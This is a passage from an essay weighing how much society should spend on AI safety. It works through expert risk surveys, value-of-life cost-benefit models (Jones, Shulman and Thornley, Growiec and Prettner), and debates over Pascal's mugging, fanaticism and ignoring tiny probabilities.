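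Small polls from the same period show researchers still disagreed. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 researchers in October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 8% found it not at all plausible. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it was low, and some said nobody knew enough to estimate it.

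### Is it still a low-probability risk?

There is a reasonable case that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the three percentage points on Metaculus are low by most standards, and a quarter of the AI authors gave 1% or less. Even someone who accepts the AI authors' median of 10% expects humanity to avoid this outcome. The incidents of 2026 made some steps towards a catastrophe look more plausible, but they did not show that the remaining steps were likely.

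On the other hand, if a doctor told people they had a 10% chance of dying in the next decade, or about 1% a year on average, few would call the risk low. About half of the AI authors gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment, though with no deadline, and they did so before the incidents and METR's report. People who accept such numbers may find it hard to explain why safety research should get only a small share of the budget.

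Both answers are defensible, because the evidence does not rule out either 0.4% or 10%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects both. He told Scripps News that he considers human extinction the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). If he is right, giving AI safety only a small share of research resources would be a strange response.

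## How much spending does ordinary cost-benefit analysis support?

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US judge Richard Posner applied the same method to much larger disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. Parson's (2007) review of the book, *The Big One*, lists its examples as asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. According to the magazine Reason, Posner put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. At that cost, $2 billion of research would pay for itself if it removed a 1-in-500,000 chance of such an attack. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) similarly estimated a cost of about $2.50 per year of life saved for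 asteroid defence, as the Lifeboat Foundation reports. He concluded that the usual values would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if humanity would die out within a generation anyway.

RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes that conclusion and also describes a calculation that values every present and future person at $50,000. That calculation would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year on asteroid defense, more than nine times the size of the world economy. Some of the main work on AI risk starts with what people alive today would pay for their own safety, partly to avoid results like this.

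### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is what a large group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. Sunstein gives the standard calculation in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*. If workers typically earn an extra $600 a year for facing a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $6 million for one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life.

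Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* how agencies get their figures for the value of a statistical life. Some figures come from asking people what they would pay for slightly more safety. Others come from what people actually pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or from how much more they earn in dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

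The astronomer Martin Rees once used a value of this kind to calculate an insurance premium against asteroids. He multiplied the probability of an impact by its consequences and concluded that it was worth spending $1 billion a year to reduce the risk. Boslough (2019) explains that the calculation assumes an impact every few million years that kills a billion people, each valued at several million dollars, and costs a decade of world output to recover from. This simplest form of the insurance argument leaves out how much of the risk the $1 billion would remove.

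### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones tried to include that missing part in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year) in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If people will give up that much for a 0.3% risk, they might reasonably make a similar sacrifice for a 1% risk from AI, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

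If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. That payment would protect the rest of the person's life, so they could spread it over the 10 or 20 years when the danger might arrive. Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could then be appropriate.

This is still a willingness to pay to remove the entire risk. To deal with spending that removes only part of it, Jones models a typical person who divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and mitigation *x*, which can be anything that lowers the risk of extinction. The person chooses *x* to maximise

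*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *β* × *V*, where *c* + *x* = *y*.

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c* now, and *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction after spending *x* on mitigation. *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and *β* discounts it slightly because it lies in the future. Spending more on mitigation means consuming less today in exchange for a better chance of surviving.

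At the best level of spending, the last dollar does the same amount of good in either use. Economists call this the first-order condition:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *β* × *V*.

The left side is the utility the person loses by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the amount by which that dollar lowers the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of the future it protects. Jones rearranges the equation to find *s*, the share of income that should go to mitigation:

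*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks that a fall of at least 0.01% is plausible, which would take a risk of 1% down to 0.9999%. He takes 1% over the next two decades as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. For the value of life, he divides $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 and gets about 180 years of consumption. The result is

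0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so it could be right to spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

For his full model, Jones had to specify how the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP removes half of that removable part, a second year's GDP removes half of what remains, and so on. If society spends a share *s* of GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

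0.5% + 0.5% × *e*^(−6.93*s*).

The best share is now 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. It is much higher than 1.8% because Jones now assumes that mitigation is much more effective. At that level, a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.275%, over 27 times the effect in the rough calculation.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
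|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove up to 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% |
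| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

Making each dollar more effective can reduce the optimal budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half, society should spend 12.5% of GDP instead of 15.8%, because it can remove most of that risk with less money.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges such as 0–2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When he raised the top of the risk range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the proportion of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

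### Why the model rarely supports a little spending

In the main simulation, optimal spending on mitigation is above zero but below 1% of GDP in only about 1.8% of runs. This fits poorly with the view of AI safety as a modest insurance premium, because the optimal amount is nearly always either large or zero.

In the baseline, the first dollar of mitigation brings about $4.20 of benefit. That benefit falls in proportion to the risk, reaching $1 when the risk is about 0.24%. Below that threshold, the best budget is zero. (A simpler approximation in Jones's paper puts the threshold at 0.33%.) Above it, the best budget grows quickly, reaching 1% of GDP (hundreds of billions of dollars) at a risk of about 0.26% and 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5%. This is because even spending a full year's GDP would remove only half of the removable risk, so spending 1% of GDP uses up very few of the good opportunities.

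The threshold exists because the first dollar has a finite return. If there were always some extremely cheap way to reduce the risk a little, even a minute risk would justify some spending. The rough calculation behind the 1.8% holds effectiveness at 0.01 however little anyone spends. This makes the first few dollars almost infinitely productive, so the answer is never zero. The two versions differ on whether safety always deserves some spending because they use different assumptions about the cheapest opportunities.

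Jones solves each simulation as though people knew how large the risk was and how well mitigation worked. A government has to choose a budget without knowing either, so it should consider the first dollar's average return across all the possibilities, and a few with very high returns can raise that average a lot. The simulations therefore don't show a one-in-three chance that spending nothing is the best policy today.

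### Paying for ten years

The large budgets in Jones's model fail the usual cost-benefit test. A person with the average consumption of $56,000 who gives up 15.8% of it for ten years pays about $88,000. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch in time periods. The formula for the remaining risk includes the effect of ten years of spending, but the cost side of the first-order condition appears to count only one year of lost consumption. Counting all ten years cuts the benefit of the first dollar from about $4.20 to 42 cents. The best budget for a 1% risk is then zero, and the risk above which any spending is worthwhile rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%.

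The same correction reduces the supported spending to zero in every row of the table except the last, which values one future generation and still supports about 2.7% of GDP. It would probably reduce spending to zero in most of the simulations as well. The rough calculation's estimate falls from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18% if people have to pay for ten years.

After the correction, justified spending still jumps from nothing to a great deal, but at higher probabilities. A 2% risk over ten years justifies no spending, a 5% risk justifies 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is well below the new threshold. If Evan Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, the model still justifies an enormous budget.

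This argument is weaker than it looks for people who think a catastrophe is unlikely. With the correction, a 1% risk supports spending on mitigation only if the spending is more effective than Jones's baseline assumes, or if people care about more than their own survival.

### From GDP to research budgets

A small share of GDP is a lot of money. Gilson (2026) reports that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, so 15.8% would be about $4.9 trillion, and the corrected rough figure of 0.18% would be about $56 billion.

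If all AI research costs $100 billion a year, a 10% share for safety would cost $10 billion, or about 0.03% of US GDP. A person can consistently think that safety deserves a tenth of AI research spending and that society should spend less than a thousandth of its income on safety. One percent of GDP is about three times the whole research budget. If Jones were right that society should spend at least that much on safety, it would be hard to defend a small safety share by arguing that a larger one would be too expensive.

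However, mitigation includes much more than research. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was lost economic activity, such as closed restaurants and cancelled trips. The equivalent for AI might be the income that companies lose by releasing their systems more slowly. Safety researchers probably could not put $310 billion a year to good use, at least for a while. Jones has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, to pay for safety research. He has also suggested international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

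He told Gilson that he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His baseline model does not show this, though it may well be true.

### A smaller programme for governments

Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending depends on a much smaller budget. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Starting from Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

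Their proposed package includes vaccine research, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, and AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each American at least a 5-in-9 chance of dying. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
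- Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefits exceed the costs even with cautious choices for the value of lives and the discount rate. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost even without any benefit to future generations. Shulman and Thornley think that a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

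The weak point is the claimed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and say that a full defence would take more space than they have. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, about a twentieth of this modest-sounding figure. With Jones's figure, Shulman and Thornley's own method gives a benefit of only about $30 billion, far less than the package would cost.

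Jones's 50% is also a guess, as was Matheny's assumption, which AI Impacts cites, that asteroid defences would be 50% effective. Because the results depend so heavily on guesses like these, evidence on what safety research achieves matters more here than a more precise estimate of the value of a life.

The package is also mostly about pandemics. Shulman and Thornley itemise about $320 billion of spending, of which at most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. The package could therefore pass the test even if the AI spending achieved nothing. On the same cautious values, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the risk from AI is about 1% over the decade, the spending would have to eliminate about 0.15% of that risk.

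I think this requirement is more plausible for a budget of $10 billion than for one of trillions, since the first $10 billion can go to the most promising work. That budget would cost about 0.003% of US GDP a year, so cost-benefit analysis can support a little spending on AI safety if the early money is unusually effective.

### Why the best spending might run out

Shulman and Thornley's analysis is also relevant to the claim that a small share is enough. They argue that policies based on an overwhelming duty to future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people today. A government that followed them might raise taxes and cut medical care to fund tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would remove it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids this because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay.

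They believe that governments would lose little by spending only what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, because the best ways of reducing extinction risk already pass that test and protective measures tend to make one another less useful. In their illustration, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and better monitoring would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes existential. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but once one is in place, the other would remove only 0.25.

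This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, which the case for a ceiling depends on. It doesn't show that returns diminish quickly enough to put the ceiling at a small share of AI research. Some safety work also makes other work more useful. For instance, a reliable test for deception would help researchers find out which training methods prevent it.

### How much risk is worth taking?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the wealth that AI could bring. In their main example, consumption grows by 30% a year if AI takes over the economy and remains friendly, and by 1.75% without a takeover. If the AI's goals conflict with human interests, everyone dies immediately. The planner accepts this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%.

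That figure depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people become richer.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (the main example) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When risk aversion is above 1, utility has a maximum that no amount of wealth can exceed. The published figures imply that, at a risk aversion of 1.5, people today already have about 99.5% of that maximum. Unlimited wealth could add only the remaining 0.5%, so the planner has very little to gain by risking everyone's life. Anyone who thinks people could be much better off than they are now should doubt the 0.28% figure.

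Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to avoid the danger if AI development went ahead anyway. Even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. When consumption grows by 30% a year, this sacrifice leaves people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, rather than permanently poor.

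The two economists conclude that society is investing far too little in AI safety. They also warn that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and that economists have little experience applying this kind of model to extinction. The 87.5% figure is the price of a guarantee, so a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on research that might not work.

### Everyday risks and the end of the world

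All the budgets that use the value of a statistical life rely on choices people make about small, familiar risks. Posner noted that these values may not apply to large risks. At $10 million per life, a person should accept about $1.7 million to play a round of Russian roulette, which carries a one-in-six chance of death. The Harvard Crimson reports that Posner thought most people would demand far more, perhaps many billions of dollars. He also thought people might completely ignore a minuscule risk because they find such probabilities hard to grasp.

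Shulman and Thornley's package avoids most of this problem. It would lower each American's risk of death by about 5 in 10,000, which is close to the risks in the studies of workers' pay. The AI part on its own is harder to judge. If its benefits only just matched its cost, it would cost each American about $30 over the decade and lower their risk of death by about 1 in 116,000. Many people might refuse to pay for that, but if they refuse because they can't picture the number, as Posner suggests, the government has little reason to do the same.

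A worker who takes a dangerous job also knows that their own death would leave their family and everyone else alive. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept more risk to their own lives than they would want humanity to accept, since other people can go on having children. If so, the usual values are too low to use for extinction, even for someone who counts only the preferences of people alive today.

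Posner's figures show how much these choices matter. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, according to a hostile commentary from the Mises Institute. That is less than the $1 quadrillion he assigned to the deaths of 100 million Americans, and it comes to under $100,000 for each person alive when he wrote.

A programme passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs. The research director needs a higher return, because her near-term work returns $3 for every $1 spent. Shulman and Thornley's package returns about $1.60 per dollar on their cautious assumptions, so she would turn it down. On their preferred assumptions it returns more than $20, so she would fund it ahead of almost everything else.

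## Does the argument still work when the probability is tiny?

A $100,000 donation to AI safety research will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe, even if the danger is real and the research is good. Three probabilities matter here: the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that all safety research together averts one, and the chance that a single donor does.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and the world spends $10 billion on research that lowers it to 0.99%. The research has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. The donor supplied one part in 100,000 of the money, so her share of that chance is one in a billion. The research director's first $1 million reduced the risk at the same rate per dollar. A researcher whose career was worth as much as $10 million of funding would have a 1 in 10 million chance.

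The donor can start with an ordinary comparison of two charities. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it saves eight lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* cites a 2019 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, prevents the death of a young child for every $3,710 it receives. At that price the donor could save 27 children, so if she cares only about people alive now, she should pay for bednets. If safety research removed a tenth of the risk instead of a hundredth, she would save 80 lives in expectation and should fund the research.

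### Future generations

The comparison changes if we also count people who have not been born yet. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for 10^16 (10 quadrillion) lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives, and the donor's one-in-a-billion chance would be worth 10 million.

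Bostrom also estimates that the future could contain 10^52 lives if most minds run on computers spread across space. Even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. On his own figures, it should be 10^30. His conclusion stays the same despite this ten-billion-fold error, which is a reason to be wary of the method, because inputs that can be so wrong without changing the decision hardly constrain it.

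Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. He quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars, but Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because killing everyone would also destroy the rest of human history. Someone who believes that never being born harms nobody can reject this view and still think extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people alive. For that person, the donor's chance is worth eight lives rather than 10 million.

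### What if later centuries are dangerous too?

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad objects that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because they leave out later risks. A person who survives a heart attack at 90 doesn't gain another 80 years. Similarly, humanity might survive this century but die out in the next.

The effect is easy to calculate. Keep Bostrom's billion people per century, each living for 100 years, and suppose that every later century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The next century begins for certain if humanity survives this one, the century after that begins with probability 1 − *r*, and so on. The expected number of future people is then

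1 billion × (1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …) = 1 billion ÷ *r*.

| Risk in each later century | Expected future people, if humanity survives this century | Value of the donor's one-in-a-billion chance |
|---|---|---|
| None for a billion years | 10 quadrillion | 10 million lives |
| 0.01% | 10 trillion | 10,000 lives |
| 1% | 100 billion | 100 lives |
| 20% | 5 billion | 5 lives |

(With today's population in place of Bostrom's cautious billion, every figure in the last two columns would be eight times larger.)

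A risk of 1% a century is enough to make the donor's gift 100,000 times less valuable. If the risk is *r* in this century and in every later one, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century's worth of people, whether *r* is 1% or 20%. So pessimism about the long run weakens the case for preventing extinction now, at least as far as future generations are concerned. Someone who thinks the present risk is high and the future is enormously valuable has to believe that the risk will later fall a long way and stay low.

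That belief could be right. People might learn to control advanced AI permanently, and some research done today might protect people for centuries. Even a small chance of this brings the large numbers back. If there is a 1% chance that later centuries will be almost free of risk, the donor's gift is worth about 100,000 lives, even if it is worth nothing in the other 99% of cases. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog *Reflective Altruism*, criticises this kind of move. It responds to a writer who defended huge estimates of the future population by pointing to a one-in-a-trillion chance of a far larger population, without much new argument for the original estimates. A person can always answer doubts about a large number this way, by attaching a small probability to a larger one.

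### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a case in which maximising expected value leads someone to act on a tiny probability. The idea and its name came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in exchange for a reward tomorrow. Pascal always maximises expected value and values each extra happy day as much as the last. The wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magical powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal gives him the wallet.

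The mugger gets Pascal to name a probability for any promise, however extravagant, before revealing the reward. Pascal is more careful earlier in the conversation, when he gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a stranger would return ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much lower chance for 2,000 times, because he doubts that the man has so much money. If he had continued to lower his estimate as the promise grew, he might have kept his wallet. He might also have asked whether some other stranger was just as likely to reward him for refusing.

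*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version of Pascal's mugging that doesn't depend on magic. The mugger asks for a free pint of beer, and he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a realistic, though minute, chance that an everyday action affects humanity's fate. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a 1 in 10^40 chance that buying the pint prevents extinction is worth a trillion lives in expectation. Anyone who funds AI safety solely because of the 10^52 figure will find it hard to refuse him.

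Wilkinson calls the willingness to take such bets fanaticism. He defines it as the view that, for any probability above zero, however small, and any sure benefit, however large, some finite benefit is large enough that having that probability of getting it is better than the sure benefit. His main example is a donor who can spend $2,000 either on saving one person from malaria for certain or on speculative physics that has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Wilkinson thinks she should fund the physics. He admits that this is counterintuitive, but replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

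His more interesting argument is that refusing to be fanatical has strange consequences. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) makes a similar argument through a story about a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that chance, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and he dies that night.

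There are three ways to avoid calling the last ticket better than the first while keeping a consistent theory, or to live with calling it better, and Beckstead and Thomas find costs in each:

- He can refuse one of the trades. Then, at some point, a tiny drop in probability matters more than any increase in the reward, however large. If he refuses because extra happy years eventually add almost nothing, he should also turn down a coin toss that pays 10^80 happy years on heads in favour of one that pays 10^10, merely because the first adds one second of misery on tails.
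- He can accept them all. Then he should prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to every finite reward. He will also value some gambles more than every prize they could possibly pay.
- He can say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is no better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

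Wilkinson adds an objection based on the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know fairly little about. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives. She also cares about the total value of everything across all of history, past and future, and is very unsure how well life went in the Indus Valley. If her uncertainty spans something like a billion lives and leaves generous room for extremes, saving one life hardly raises the chance that the total passes any particular level. The one-in-a-billion long shot, with enough lives at stake, raises that chance more at every level, so she has to prefer it. Yet she knows that if she studied the Indus Valley and learned the truth, she would go back to preferring the sure thing, whatever she found.

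This is a real problem for people who reject fanaticism and also care about the total. It is less clear whether it is worse than funding the physics. Barrett (*In Defence of Moderation*) reports that his convictions against fanaticism grow stronger the more he reflects on these cases.

### Ignoring small probabilities

One simple response is to treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, as Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The threshold is hard to choose. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists some proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance of a 56-year-old man dying on a given day, which he thought reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks people can reasonably differ.

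Monton's threshold works well in the two main cases. The mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion falls below it, so Pascal keeps his wallet, while the donor's one in a billion is two million times higher than the threshold. Under Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold, the donor should ignore her chance of preventing a catastrophe.

But thresholds as high as theirs fail when small risks add up. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100. If a driver makes 10,000 trips in her life, the risk on each is about one in a million. Buffon and Condorcet would both let her ignore that risk every time, so she would never wear a seatbelt. The post suggests that she should instead treat wearing a seatbelt as a general commitment that reduces the whole 1% risk. Monton's threshold is low enough to largely avoid this problem. On a 50-mile trip, the driver could ignore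 the danger only if she made a separate decision roughly every 0.04 millimetres.

The donor can likewise consider what everyone's gifts achieve together. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for helping the far future, partly because the relevant probability may be the whole group's. In the example, that is 1 in 10,000. Looking at the whole group doesn't justify paying the mugger, though. If all 8 billion people handed their wallets to muggers like this one, the chance that any of them got the promised reward would still be less than one in a million.

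However, it isn't always obvious which actions belong together. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore improbable outcomes will act differently depending on how they divide up the possibilities. If the donor divides them by whether extinction happens, its 1% chance is above every proposed threshold, so she can't ignore it and can give full weight to a gift that makes it slightly less likely. Given the same facts, she could instead divide them by whether her own gift makes the difference, which has a one-in-a-billion chance, and Condorcet would tell her to ignore it.

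Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. This avoids some problems with dividing up outcomes, but the value of a prospect still changes abruptly at the threshold. Creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a more modest defence. It argues that people sometimes have good reason to round a very small probability down to zero, because their evidence usually isn't fine enough to support a definite number. This applies to the pint of beer, since nobody has evidence that could tell 1 in 10^40 from 1 in 10^60, or from a chance of doing harm. It applies less clearly to the donor. Her one in a billion is small partly because she gives a small fraction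 of the money, and she knows that fraction quite accurately. Her evidence is weak for the 1% risk and for how much of it research removes.

### The dismal theorem

Tiny probabilities can also dominate a cost-benefit analysis that gives no special weight to future generations. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some conditions, there is no limit to how much people today would give up to guarantee people in an uncertain future one more dollar. He called this result the dismal theorem.

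The result depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they become worse. If risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose income has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. The table shows the dollar's value multiplied by the probability that people will be that poor.

| Future income, compared with today's | Value of an extra dollar | Fat tail: probability, then value × probability | Thin tail: probability, then value × probability |
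|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 100 | 1%, giving 1 | 1%, giving 1 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 0.1%, giving 10 | 0.001%, giving 0.1 |
| One thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.01%, giving 100 | 0.000001%, giving 0.01 |

The total settles at about 1.1 with the thin tail because each worse disaster adds less to it. With the fat tail, each worse disaster adds ten times as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit and the least likely disasters matter most. Weitzman thought fat tails were hard to rule out because people have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data, and the true spread may be much wider than anything they have seen.

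William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and people have to be so averse to risk that the value of a dollar rises without limit as income approaches zero. Society must also be unable to learn about the danger and respond in time. If the value of a dollar is capped at 10,000, for instance, the fat-tailed column adds up to about 12 instead of infinity. Weitzman still has a good point, because raising the cap to 1 million raises the total to about 122, and nobody has much evidence about where the cap belongs.

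The theorem gives less support to AI safety research than it might seem to, because it concerns the value of a dollar that is certain to reach people in a ruined world, and research offers no such certainty. If people put a finite value on their own lives, as the usual cost-benefit methods assume, they will pay only a finite amount to avoid a given risk of extinction. Weitzman's reasoning better fits an AI disaster that leaves destitute survivors, but even then someone would have to show that the money would reach them.

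### Wanting to make a difference

Many people want to know that they personally did some good, and such a donor may prefer saving 27 children for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone. Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that this wish can conflict with wanting the world to be better. Beckstead and Thomas, who cite their work, think their objections apply to every theory that avoids fanaticism by refusing one of the devil's trades.

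The conflict arises when people are cautious about the difference they make. Suppose a flood will leave either no survivors or ten, with equal probability. One rescue plan adds a survivor in either case, leaving 1 or 11. A second plan adds 12 survivors if there would have been none, but results in eight fewer if there would have been ten, leaving 12 or 2. The second plan is better for the village, since an equal chance of 2 or 12 survivors beats an equal chance of 1 or 11. But a rescuer who is cautious about the difference she makes may choose the first, because it guarantees that she saves somebody. If many donors think like her, their combined choices can produce a result that they all consider worse.

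Donors have some reason to be cautious about bets with a tiny chance of success. Wilkinson discusses Monton's argument that people live only once and make too few decisions for their long shots to average out. He replies that the world contains countless decision-makers, so even fanatical bets will eventually succeed if enough people take them. This reply works for bets that succeed or fail independently, but AI safety donors are all betting on the same event. If 100,000 of them give $100,000 each, by far the most likely result is that none of them prevents a catastrophe, and humanity can't repeat the century to let the results average out. Expected value may still be the right guide for these donors, but it needs a justification other than long-run averages.

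### Where the Pascal objection applies

A single donor's chance of averting a catastrophe is a poor test of whether AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, because that chance shrinks whenever more people share the cost. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares such causes to voting, where one ballot also has little chance of deciding the result. A better test is to ask how likely the research as a whole is to avert a catastrophe, and how many lives must be at stake for that chance to justify the funding.

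At $3,710 per life, $10 billion spent on bednets would save about 2.7 million children. This is a demanding standard, since malaria charities probably couldn't use that much money at that price. Safety research does better only if the number of lives at stake exceeds 2.7 million divided by the chance of success.

| Chance that $10 billion of research prevents extinction | Lives that must be at stake |
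|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 8 billion, about the number of people alive |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 billion |
| 1 in 37,000 | 100 billion, the future population if later risks stay at 1% a century |
| 1 in 3.7 billion | 10 quadrillion, the most that Bostrom's cautious figures allow on Earth |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.7 million trillion |

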